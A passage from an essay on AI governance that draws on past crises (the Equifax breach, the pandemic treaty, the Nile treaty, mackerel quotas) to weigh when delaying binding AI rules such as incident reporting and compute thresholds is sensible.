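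The 2017 theft of personal data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax had a similar result. Congress held hearings and made it free to freeze credit records, but it did not pass a general national law on reporting data breaches. One obstacle was disagreement over whether a national law should override stronger state laws, which also divides Congress over AI.

Covid-19 led to a pandemic treaty, but governments did not adopt it until May 2025, more than five years after the virus began to spread, and the United States did not take part. Governments left the hardest subject, how to share virus samples and the medicines developed from them, for a later annex. The Nile negotiators had done the same with Article 14(b).

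A disaster makes people demand action but doesn't determine which action they get. After the 2003 blackout, making the standards that had been violated compulsory was an obvious remedy. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, a reporting law would gain support in the same way only if people believed that earlier reports could have prevented it. Otherwise, governments might restrict exports or take over an AI laboratory. Supporters of reporting laws could therefore strengthen their case by keeping a record of near misses that resemble the accidents they fear.

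### When is it sensible to wait?

Governments still know too little about AI to write some rules that will last. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. They also describe evaluation as an immature science. Small changes in a question's wording can change the score significantly, and a model that answers difficult biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. A treaty that banned every model scoring above a certain level might ban many harmless models and miss a dangerous one.

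Scientific advice on mackerel catches shows how quickly a fixed number can become wrong. Scientists advised a 77% cut in catches for 2026, according to MSC's *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need*. Jonassen (2026) reports in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* that a year later they more than doubled the recommended catch because the spawning stock was back above its precautionary limit. A treaty that fixed the catch in tonnes would have been badly out of date within a year, while one that fixed each country's percentage and tied the total to the latest advice would have adjusted well. Uncertainty is a good reason to make numbers easy to change, but a weaker reason to have no binding rule.

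Waiting also has drawbacks. While the Nile countries argued over one clause, Ethiopia finished its dam, and Egypt and Sudan lost most of their chance to influence how it was built. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, thinks the long delay in bringing the treaty into force contributed to the dispute over the dam.

A delay is useful if there is a question to answer, someone has the money to answer it, and the rule takes effect on a set date regardless. Duties that don't depend on the answer should begin in the meantime. Europe's early measurements of air pollution met much of this standard, because governments later used them to set targets. Article 14(b) did not meet it. The negotiators set a six-month limit, but it would start only once the commission existed, and opponents of the treaty could slow the commission down.

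By the same standard, the EU's Digital Omnibus falls in between, because it sets firm dates for the rules on high-risk systems but also postpones incident reporting, which could have started earlier. The American cyber-reporting law also set a deadline, but the agency missed it without consequence. Congress could have made the agency's draft rule take effect automatically if no final rule was ready by then. Businesses that thought the draft too broad would then have had a strong reason to help finish a better one.
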